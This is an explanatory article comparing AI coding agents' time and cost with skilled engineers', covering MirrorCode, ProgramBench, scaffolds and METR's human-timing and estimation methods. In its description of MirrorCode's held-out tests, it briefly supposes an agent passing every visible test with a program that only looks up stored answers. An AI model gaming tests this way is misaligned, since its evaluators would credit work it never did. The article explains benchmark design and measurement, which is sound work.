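# Comparing the time and cost of AI agents and skilled professionals on software tasks

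## What a time-and-cost comparison measures

A time-and-cost comparison measures the hours and dollars an AI agent spends on a software task against what a skilled engineer would need for the same work. An agent is an AI model that works by itself, over many steps, on a task a person assigns. It writes code, edits files, runs commands, reads error messages and tries again until it hands in a result or runs out of budget.

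An often-repeated example comes from *MirrorCode*, a coding test that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and launched in June 2026. The agent has to write a program that behaves like an existing one without seeing the original's source code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code that biologists use to handle evolutionary trees, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

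### The four parts of a comparison

Every comparison of time or cost has four parts: a task, a standard for when the task is done, a figure for the professional and a figure for the agent. Changing any one of them changes the comparison.

The task in the gotree claim is to reproduce the behaviour of a working program. The agent could run the original (the reference program) on any input, see the output and read the documentation. This gave it an exact specification, which few engineers get in ordinary work.

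It also matters whether the work is really one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share them out. A reader's comment on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) makes a similar objection to MirrorCode, that most of its programs are collections of standard functions, each small enough for a model to manage. Epoch AI argues that without the source code an agent must work out the structure of the whole program for itself. The objection has some force for gotree, because an agent can probably tackle its 40-odd commands more or less one at a time. It is weaker for pkl, Apple's configuration language, because the language's features have to work together. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl as well, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI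 466*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders.

The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method for comparing models, sets the standard for "done". MirrorCode has 25 programs to rebuild, with hundreds to thousands of tests for each. Each test runs the new program and the reference program on the same input, and their outputs must match exactly. The agent can see some of the tests as it works, but never sees the held-out tests, which are about 34% of the total on average. If Epoch AI showed the agent every test, the agent could pass them all with a program that looks up stored answers and doesn't work on any other input.

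Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program passes all its tests. By that rule, Opus 4.7 did not solve gotree. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's account, the best attempts by any model passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a little-used command for dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, which seems fair, but its main text says "solved". The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, a press report on the launch, and Clark both repeat the 14 hours and the $251 without mentioning the failed test. That failure would hardly bother most users of gotree, but the choice of threshold affects the whole benchmark. The Decoder notes that models that fail a task typically still pass 90% or more of its tests. Opus 4.7's solve rate, the share of attempts that met the full standard, was 56%.

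An employer would apply yet another standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR likewise found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it uses automatic tests.

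The human figure can be a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people who attempted the same task, or an estimated human time, which is someone's judgment of how long a person would take. The 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is an estimate, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. Any figure also depends on who does the task. An engineer who has maintained gotree for years would presumably need far less time than one who is new to it.

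### What the agent figure is made of

A language model only takes in and produces text. It acts on a computer through a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its memory. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. Epoch AI's simple scaffold for MirrorCode gave the model a command line, a text editor, a tool for running the visible tests and another for submitting the finished program. The agent had no internet access. On long runs, the record of the work outgrows what the model can read at once, so the scaffold condenses it to let the model continue.

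Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies bill by the token. An agent uses many tokens because it keeps rereading its earlier work and the results of its commands. The inference cost of a run is the cost of operating the model on the task, usually the number of tokens multiplied by the list price per token. The $251 is the inference cost of one run. Other successful rebuilds of gotree, by Opus 4.7 and by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in several programming languages, cost between $100 and $400, according to the MirrorCode paper in a passage Clark quotes.

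The amount researchers are willing to spend on an agent affects the result. Epoch AI points out that many coding benchmarks stop an agent after about $1 to $10, even on work that would take a person weeks. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 for a single run, and the agent worked on it for 19 days. An agent that fails on a $10 budget might have succeeded with $250, so its result means little unless the reader knows the budget.

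Contamination, meaning a model's exposure in training to the tasks or solutions it is later tested on, is a separate problem. The MirrorCode targets are open-source programs, so models' training data probably included their code. An agent that remembers parts of gotree has an advantage over an engineer who starts from nothing, and the comparison would then count work that other people did years ago as the agent's. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several that showed none and failed on some that did, so memory does not seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped.

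### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Elapsed time is calendar time from the start of a task to its end, including nights and weekends. Working hours are the hours a person actively spends on it. For an agent that runs without a break, the 14 hours are elapsed time. For a person the two measures differ, because a full-time engineer works only about 40 of the 168 hours in a calendar week. Someone waiting for the program cares about elapsed time, while someone deciding how to use a team's labour cares about working hours. A comparison of an agent's hours with a person's weeks needs to specify which measure it uses.

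An agent's bill depends on how many tokens it uses, so a run on slow servers can take twice as long as one on fast servers and cost the same. METR does not publish exact running times for agents because they vary so much with the company running the model and the details of the setup. The 14 hours therefore partly reflect the speed of the machines running Opus 4.7.

Using an agent also takes people's time. METR (2026) argues that to learn how much an agent speeds up real work, researchers must measure the time a person spends writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code by hand. Inference cost includes none of this time. In the MirrorCode runs, the agent worked without human intervention and a program checked whether it had passed, but a company that wanted to use the rebuilt gotree would need someone to check it.

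The fourth quantity is human time used as a measure of difficulty, as in METR's best-known statistic, the time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. An agent with a ten-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, but the agent may finish it in two. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer steps. They often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error, and they have less to look up.

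Time horizons and run times are easy to confuse because both are given in hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, which measures the difficulty of tasks by human effort. The next model, Opus 4.7, rebuilt gotree in a run that lasted 14 hours, and Epoch AI estimates that the same task would take up to several hundred hours of human work. Comparing the 12 and 14 hours therefore doesn't show whether the newer model can keep going longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpret METR's chart of time horizons because its measures are complex.

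### Three designs and the question each can answer

**Agent against person on the same task.** Researchers give an agent and a skilled person the same assignment and record how each does. METR built its time horizons mainly this way, starting with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and resources as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. This design shows whether an agent can do a self-contained piece of work and how its time and cost compare with a person's.

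The person in these trials is new to the task. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might be much faster. Even when the agent is faster or cheaper, the comparison doesn't measure how much more a team would produce by using one.

**Comparing people with AI to people without it** measures uplift, which is how much more or how much faster people produce when they can use an agent or a simpler AI assistant. If access to the tool is assigned at random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from skill or easier assignments. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) discusses a randomised study in which experienced developers took longer when they had access to AI, even as models' benchmark scores were rising fast. The tools in that study are now old.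 Both findings can be true, because a model can do well on tidy, self-contained tasks and still slow down an expert working in a large, familiar project.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that the two designs can give very different results on the same tasks. Clark recounts that in August 2025 the company had people try to get a four-legged robot to carry out various tasks. Those with access to Claude were about twice as effective as those without it, and spent 181 minutes on the tasks. The model, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks at all by itself. In May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, did all but one of them in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Neither of the 2025 results, for people with Claude and for the model alone, could have been inferred from the other.

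According to Clark's headline, the newer model worked 20 times faster than a previous human record, which people had set with Claude's help. The agent failed to return a ball to its starting position, a task people had also struggled with.

In the gotree claim, an agent does the task and researchers estimate how long a person would have taken. This lets them study work that would keep an engineer busy for weeks or months, which is expensive to time. They learn roughly how long a person would need for the largest job an agent can finish, but they can't calculate an exact ratio because the human time is an estimate.

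The most impressive comparisons tend to have the least certain human times, because estimates become more common as the tasks get longer. Cotra notes that even in METR's own collection, the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, and Newsroom America reported that some of the new tasks had estimated human times far beyond those of the original set.

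Researchers can also apply time estimates to work that people have already done with AI. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. These figures don't measure uplift because the study had no comparison group working without AI. Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

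## Rebuilding a program without its source code as a test task

The gotree task is an example of reimplementation, which means rebuilding a program without its source code, the text its developers wrote. In 2026, two groups built large reimplementation tests for agents. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, which has 25 programs, and *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 met the full standard in 56% of its attempts on MirrorCode but did not fully rebuild any program in ProgramBench. This gap probably comes more from how the two groups set up the task than from the programs they chose.

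### Why evaluators choose reimplementation

Most software assignments leave many details unspecified. An engineer adding an export function, for example, will ask colleagues which formats matter and how to handle damaged files. An automatic test can't accept every sensible answer to those questions. Yang and colleagues describe two faults that earlier researchers found in coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a widely used set of repair tasks on existing software. Some tests required things the assignment never mentioned, and others accepted incorrect solutions.

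A working reference program largely removes the first fault. The agent can find the output a test requires by running the same command on the original. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses a certain option. The agent still has to work out which commands to run, but each one gives a definite answer. The researchers audited their 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation.

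Scoring is simple too, because a computer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Nobody has to read the new code, so the agent can organise it in any way that works. Many earlier tests of building software from scratch gave the model a skeleton to fill in. Commit0, for example, removes the contents of every function in 54 Python libraries and keeps the outline. A model can do well on that without deciding how to divide a program into parts, but reimplementation requires it to make those decisions as well.

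Evaluators can also get very large tasks this way without writing them, because they use finished open-source programs. The programs in ProgramBench range from 212 to about 2.7 million lines of code.

However, lines of code are a rough measure of the work. In Clark's list of MirrorCode programs, a tool that selects and reorders the columns of a table has 87,000 lines, more than the 61,000 of Apple's configuration language pkl, probably because the count covers the larger toolkit that includes the tool. Agents also tend to write shorter programs than the originals. Among ProgramBench attempts that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median rebuild had 1,173 lines and the median original 3,068. Some of that difference must come from missing features, since most of these rebuilds were incomplete. Still, when an agent is said to have rebuilt a 16,000-line program, that number is the length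 of the original, and the agent may have written much less.

### How MirrorCode works

The 25 programs include small Unix utilities, tools for converting and searching data, bioinformatics software, interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), code checkers, and cryptography and compression software. All of them work from a command line, where the user types a command with some options and the program prints text. Epoch AI sorts them by size into 10 small programs and 15 medium or large ones. It has published 22 of the 25 and keeps the other three as a private test set.

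Each task pairs a program with a programming language in which the agent has to rebuild it. The 22 public programs and six possible languages make 132 tasks.

The agent has an execute-only copy of the reference program, so it can run the program but not read the file. It can run the visible tests on its own version at any point without ending the attempt, to see which tests that version still fails.

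When the agent submits its work, Epoch AI copies the code to a separate environment that does not contain the original program and runs all the tests there, including the held-out third. The output must match exactly, including error messages and formatting, so a rebuild that prints 0.10 where the original prints 0.1 fails that test. Some tests come from the original developers' test collections and some from real-world data, and Epoch AI generated others with the help of a language model.

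### gotree and the 100% threshold

Gotree handles evolutionary trees, which are branching diagrams that show how species or strains of a virus descend from common ancestors. If gotree follows the benchmark's average, about 680 of its 2,001 tests are held out. The best rebuilds failed only one test, which concerned a command for changing the dates attached to a tree.

Epoch AI says these rebuilds cover essentially all the functions in the task, yet they count as failures in the solve rate. There is a good argument for such a strict threshold, because the share of tests a program passes is hard to interpret when one mistake can cause a single test to fail or a hundred.

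*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ProgramBench task in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to rebuild gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates with data. Early in the run, the agent retrieved the full list of gomplate's function groups, but it didn't return to six of them in the next 25 steps and left them out of the finished program. The program failed 126 tests because of this omission. In another attempt, a smaller model wrote a function for producing number sequences with the wrong kind of input and output, and the function failed 25 of its 43 tests.

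A program that passes 95% of its tests may therefore have a trivial formatting error repeated in many places, or it may lack an entire feature. Yang and colleagues make the same point and recommend using the share of tests passed only to compare models. They say even one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw, though in gotree's case it apparently didn't.

The strict threshold has its own drawback, because it becomes harder to meet as the number of tests grows. If a rebuild has the same chance *p* of passing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all *n* tests is *pⁿ*. With a 99.9% chance on each test, the rebuild would pass a set of 224 tests about 80% of the time, a set of 770 about 46% of the time and gotree's 2,001 only about 14% of the time. Real failures come in clusters, as the gomplate example shows, so these figures exaggerate the effect. But a thoroughly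 tested program is still a harder task than an equally complicated program with few tests.

### What the models achieved on MirrorCode

Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

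The MirrorCode paper, which Clark quotes, reports that across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Four more, which must include gotree, had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Lowering the threshold to 99% would raise the count to 21, or from 68% to 84% of the programs.

The 68% is higher than any single model's solve rate because it takes the best attempt by any model in any language, while a solve rate averages over attempts. Opus 4.7 may have rebuilt some programs on only some attempts, so its 56% solve rate does not mean it can reliably rebuild 14 of the 25.

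The reader who objected that MirrorCode's programs are collections of small functions also complained, in a comment on Epoch AI's newsletter, that the 56% comes largely from the simplest tasks. This is partly right, because small programs make up 10 of the 25, and all the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identification codes. But 17 programs were rebuilt perfectly, so at least seven of those must be medium or large.

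The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks Python code for errors and tidies its layout. They also had particular trouble with part of a mathematics package and with mailauth, a library that checks whether emails are authentic.

Accounts of the launch disagree on whether any model rebuilt a large program. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. The paper, in the passage that Clark quotes, says that models "successfully reimplemented" large programs, and it names pkl as one that Opus 4.7 rebuilt. Most likely, the paper uses the phrase loosely, since it also applies it to gotree, where the best version failed a test. If the best version of pkl also failed a test, no program in the large group met the 100% standard, but Opus 4.7 came very close on at least one program much bigger than gotree. Pkl may instead have had a perfect run and belong to the medium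 group. Either way, the claim that agents can rebuild large programs depends on whether a near-perfect result counts as success.

Epoch AI also keeps a leaderboard that it updates as new models appear. The leaderboard scores are not comparable with the paper's 56%, 44% and 32%. The leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Each model rebuilds them in two languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada, and gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks.

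Dropping the small programs alone can change a score substantially. If every program counted equally, a model that always rebuilt the 10 small programs and four of the others would score 56% on the full set but 27% on the leaderboard, which excludes the small programs.

The limits differ as well. The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, while the paper allowed 1 billion for all but the large programs. The higher limit should help models that make good use of a long run. But the leaderboard also stops each attempt after seven days, so the 19-day run that Epoch AI describes would not have finished. The paper set no time limit. A newer model's leaderboard score can therefore be lower than Opus 4.7's 56% even if the newer model is better.

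### How ProgramBench works

Yang and colleagues wanted a much larger set of programs, so they automated most of the work. They looked for open-source projects that produce a working program, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each project into a task. The agent compiled the program, wrote tests for it, and removed the source code and any documentation that described the program's inner workings.

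The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code as well as run the program. It measured how much of the code its tests reached and kept adding tests for the parts they missed. The researchers threw out tests that the original program did not pass consistently or that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests reached 80% of the lines of code on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests.

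The agent gets the execute-only program, the documentation and any files it could not reasonably make itself, such as images. It can write in any programming language, but it has no internet access and never sees the tests. The tests cover what the program prints and its other visible effects, such as the files it creates.

Yang and colleagues report that, at launch, none of the nine models passed all the tests for any of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs (six programs), Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models never reached 95%. The models tended to do poorly on the same programs. They did best on simple tools such as fzf, which searches through lists, and worst on big systems such as the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

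### Why the two benchmarks give such different results

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took both tests, so the difference can't be only a matter of which models the researchers tried.

| | MirrorCode, as in the paper | ProgramBench, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds, on average | None |
| Programming language | Set by the evaluators | Chosen by the agent |
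| Limits on an attempt | 1 billion tokens except on large programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Full solve rate, Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |
| Full solve rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 0% |

The choice of programs explains only part of the gap between the MirrorCode and ProgramBench results. ProgramBench includes some famously complex software, such as FFmpeg, and an agent that failed on it might well have succeeded on gotree. But the median ProgramBench program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has a few hundred. Models had little trouble with MirrorCode's small programs, yet none fully rebuilt even the smallest programs in ProgramBench.

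Visible tests probably matter more. On MirrorCode, an agent can see which of the visible tests its program fails and keep working. On ProgramBench, the agent has to judge for itself when it has finished, and agents tended to stop early. In 98.1% of runs, they submitted their work before reaching any limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per program and typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step.

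Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the limits did not hold the models back. That seems right for most of the runs, but the agents had not necessarily done all they could, since an agent that believes its program is complete has no reason to use the rest of its time. In the gomplate attempt, for example, the agent already had the names of the six missing function groups. If it had also had a representative share of the tests, some of the 126 failures would have appeared as soon as it ran them. Rerunning ProgramBench with two thirds of the tests visible would show how large this effect is.

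The agent can also learn from the visible tests which details matter. A program has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an agent without examples has to guess which ones the tests will cover. MirrorCode's examples reduce that guessing, which makes the task more like a job where the client has supplied a long list of worked cases.

**Budget.** The gotree run took 14 hours, so ProgramBench's six-hour limit would have cut it off less than halfway through. Few ProgramBench runs reached the limit, but Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of its 200 programs. Opus 4.7's ProgramBench runs cost an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for the gotree run.

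Other evidence also suggests that long runs are worth paying for. When Epoch AI published preliminary MirrorCode results in April 2026, Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree. *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), an Axis of Ordinary newsletter that relayed the announcement, reported that models were still making progress on harder programs when they reached their token limits, and that Opus 4.6 would plausibly have rebuilt pkl with a larger budget. By June, Opus 4.7 had rebuilt pkl, or nearly so, but because it is a newer model, its success does not show how much the budget mattered.

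A larger time budget and visible tests also work together. Failing tests show an agent that it should keep looking for errors, but they help little unless it has enough time left to fix them.

Both groups used simple scaffolds, so scaffolding is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their launch results. But it clearly affects later ProgramBench scores.

### Later scores on ProgramBench

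Chen and colleagues split the job between two agents. The first only studies the original program, trying extreme inputs, provoking errors and combining options, and then writes a specification. The second writes the code from this specification. Across four models, the share of tests passed rose by between 6.9% and 21.3% compared with the simple scaffold from the ProgramBench launch. This supports the view that agents often fail because they start writing before they know what the program does. Full solutions remained very rare. In July 2026 Chen and colleagues put the rate for the strongest models, including GPT-5.5, at under 1%, or at most one of the 200 programs.

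In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (September 2026) tried a scaffold in which a controller manages the run and workers carry out the steps. The controller reviews the run's output so far, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns one to a worker. With this scaffold, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.5% of the tests per program, compared with 58.0% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. With a simpler controller and the same workers and budget, it passed 63.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved much less, from 65.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 67.2% with the scaffold.

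Changing the scaffold can raise a model's score by 13.5 percentage points. This is more than the 12-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on MirrorCode, although the two figures are based on scores that measure different things. The gain also varies by model, so a ranking made with one scaffold may not hold with another.

These averages are shares of tests passed, not solve rates. A model could pass 71.5% of the tests on average without completing a single program, so that figure isn't directly comparable to MirrorCode's 56%, which uses a different standard.

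Scores may also rise because developers have begun to train models on this kind of task. Yang and colleagues noted at launch that their task-making method could also produce training data, and *ProgramGym* (2026), published in October, presents a collection of training environments for agents that reproduce programs. Such training could make agents better at software work in general. It could also make them good at reimplementation in particular, for instance by teaching them to probe a program thoroughly before writing any code. In that case, a higher score would be weaker evidence of how well they handle other large projects.

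### Starting from a written specification

SWE-AGI, another benchmark for building software from scratch, gives the agent written specifications instead of a running program. This is closer to a job in which a client provides a document and no earlier version of the software exists. The task also depends on how complete the document is, because the agent has no original program to check when a passage is ambiguous.

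Ordinary documentation would not be enough. The gomplate description that Chen and colleagues reproduce explains what the tool is for and gives three examples of its use, but it does not list gomplate's many functions or describe what each one prints when its input is wrong. An agent that could not run gomplate to find this out would have to guess, and a test that required an exact match would often reject reasonable guesses. A benchmark based on documents therefore needs software with an unusually detailed specification, which limits the programs it can use.

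## Finding how long a skilled person would take

Once a benchmark has set the task and the standard for success, researchers can find how long a skilled person would take by timing people on the task, asking someone who knows the work for an estimate, or having a language model estimate it. Timing people gives the best evidence but costs the most. The figure of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is an estimate made without timing anyone.

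### How METR timed people

METR's study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, on three sets of tasks. The shortest are 66 single-step decisions that take a few seconds each, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. METR staff did these in a web application that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection covering software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.

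Outside contractors did the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices so that reviewers could catch cheating. METR paid them bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other contractors.

For each HCAST task, METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. One very slow person affects this less than the ordinary average. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. RE-Bench problems have no finishing point, and contractors tried to get the best score they could, so METR counted each problem as eight hours of work. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem.

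About 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced 286 usable times. METR left out the other 38% because the person failed or because of a problem such as using a forbidden AI tool.

Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that contractors could drop a task when stuck, and that most attempts ended at eight hours anyway. The contributor imagines one task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every length equally likely, and another that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours. With an eight-hour limit, successful attempts at both tasks would last between 1 and 8 hours and average about 4.5, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. The difference would show up only in the failure rates, about 22% for the shorter task and 93% for the longer one.

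In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's results to account for the failed attempts. Models' time horizons became 28% to 47% longer, because the tasks they had solved turned out to take people longer. In a direct comparison of hours, the same correction would make the agent look faster relative to the person. ErnestScribbler also raises a possible bias that only METR has the data to check. If stronger contractors took the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks.

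**Differences between people** are another source of error. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives a rough idea of how far one person's time can be from the typical time. Averaging reduces the error. If people's differences are independent, the geometric mean of four people's times would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. METR had an average of just under four successful times for each HCAST task that anyone completed under its conditions.

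Replying to the HCAST contributor, one of the METR paper's authors says that baselining had cost more than $150,000, excluding infrastructure and payments to task designers. That is about $60 an hour over all 2,529 hours. At that rate, one attempt at gotree lasting between 2 and 17 forty-hour weeks would cost roughly $5,000 to $40,000. Several people would have to try it to get a usable average, and some of them would probably give up.

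The cost helps explain why so few long tasks have measured times. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues cover both baselining and difficulty estimation in an appendix, and they say in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". For tasks as long as the newest ones, a few timed attempts can help check the estimates but are unlikely to replace them.

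### Newcomers and maintainers

One objection to the method is that the contractors in METR's trials had never seen the code before. People who regularly maintain a program have what Kwa and colleagues call context, which is information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. A maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs in the same package and know where to look. They also know whether their organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to find all of this out, or guess, while being timed.

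METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix a small set of issues in METR's own code. At that ratio, a repair that takes a maintainer half an hour would take a contractor between two and a half and nine hours. An agent that finished it in one hour would be slower than the maintainer but much faster than the contractor.

METR replies that agents are newcomers too. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on the same internal issues and compared their success rates with those expected from the rest of the task collection. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. An issue that a maintainer can fix in half an hour is about as hard for an agent as a self-contained task that takes a person several hours. METR also designs most of its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that they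 are fair to both people and agents.

This is a good answer if the human time is meant to measure difficulty, though it rests on only a few issues. It doesn't help an employer who already has a maintainer, for whom the relevant figure is the half hour. A comparison based on contractors would exaggerate what the agent saves that employer. Self-contained tasks are also less like ordinary jobs, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists lack of realism as its first objection to METR's chart.

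In a reimplementation task, nobody is allowed to see the original source code. Gotree's maintainers already know it, so timing them would break that rule. The fairest person to time would be an experienced engineer who has never worked on gotree. That engineer may not know about evolutionary trees, though, and the measured time would then include learning about them.

### Where the 2 to 17 weeks come from

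On its MirrorCode page, Epoch AI introduces its range for gotree, 2 to 17 weeks, with the words "We believe". It doesn't describe a method there or mention anyone attempting the task. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a web summary of Epoch AI's preliminary results, quotes Epoch AI as introducing the same range with the more cautious "We guess". Because the range did not change, the change from "guess" to "believe" probably doesn't reflect new evidence.

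The range may reflect uncertainty about how long a typical engineer would need, or it may cover the difference between fast and slow engineers. Epoch AI refers only to "a human engineer" and doesn't describe the person's experience or knowledge of the subject. The times taken by contractors and maintainers in METR's trial differed by a factor of 5 to 18, so the choice of engineer could account for the whole range.

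How long the engineer would spend on rare cases is also uncertain. A competent person might get most of the 40-odd commands working fairly soon and then need weeks to match every error message and unusual date format. Opus 4.7's version failed one test, so a fair estimate would allow the engineer to stop at the same point.

An estimate like this takes an expert perhaps only an hour or two. Its typical error is unknown for projects that last weeks, because so few people have been timed on them. Estimates for shorter tasks give some idea of what can go wrong.

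SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the software-repair benchmark, includes annotators' estimates of how long each repair would take. Kwa and colleagues compared these estimates with contractors' actual times and found that the annotators had underestimated the time needed for the easiest tasks. The annotators may have left out the time a newcomer needs to understand the code before changing it.

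The HCAST contributor describes an error that was probably in the opposite direction. Nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's conditions, so METR had to estimate the time. It relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and it paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor believes the tester was honest but still distrusts the arrangement. METR's data also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one of these times is wrong if the versions are labeled correctly.

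METR made estimates like this for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, using the length of informal test runs and the times for similar tasks. The contributor repeated METR's analysis without these estimates and found that the overall trend hardly changed. METR may have corrected its estimates well, or the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no agent of the time could solve them, so errors in their times had little effect. If the second explanation is right, the errors matter more now that agents can complete much longer tasks.

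Epoch AI could narrow the gotree range without paying for a complete rebuild. It could time several engineers on a few of the commands and use the results to estimate the rest. This would still miss some of the work of designing the program as a whole, but the estimate would be based partly on measured hours.

### Estimates made by language models

Language models can also make the estimates, as in Epoch AI's study of Codex contributors. Using a model is cheap enough to do for thousands of pieces of work.

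Amy Deng of METR developed the method. In a prototype published in February, METR (2026) used a language model to analyze 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times.

METR also compared the model's estimates with estimates by people, and Epoch AI reports that the two were consistently within a factor of 2 to 3 of each other. If the model estimates 10 hours for a task, a person's estimate could therefore be as low as 3 or as high as 30. This agreement shows that the model can stand in for a human estimator, but not that either estimate matches the time the work actually takes. If engineers tend to underestimate a certain kind of work, a model with the same bias would still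 pass the check.

In its Codex study, Epoch AI applied a version of the method to 7,524 changes that the project had accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated the time for each change, and Epoch AI used the median estimate. It gave the models the title and description of the change, the number of lines changed in each file, the developers' notes and a sample of the code.

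Epoch AI told the models to imagine an experienced engineer who works alone, already knows the project, and has an ordinary editor, documentation and a web browser but no AI. The estimate includes design, testing and debugging but not meetings or waiting for reviews. Epoch AI also told the models not to rely on the number of lines, since renaming something across 500 lines may be quick while 60 lines of difficult logic can take a day.

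The models' estimates agreed closely on which changes would take longer, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. They agreed much less on the number of hours, and for the median change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The correlations can still be high because a correlation ignores differences of scale. If one model estimates three changes at 1, 4 and 10 hours and another estimates them at 2.5, 10 and 25, the correlation is 1, the highest possible, even though the second model's estimates are 2.5 times the first's.

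The models' estimates are therefore better for comparing pieces of work than for determining how long each would take. This makes the share of working days with more than 24 hours of work uncertain. The models estimated that share at 8% in the second quarter of 2026, and estimated that 25% of days had at least 12 hours of work. If the true times were twice the estimates, the share would be 25% instead of 8%, and if they were half the estimates, it would be below 8%.

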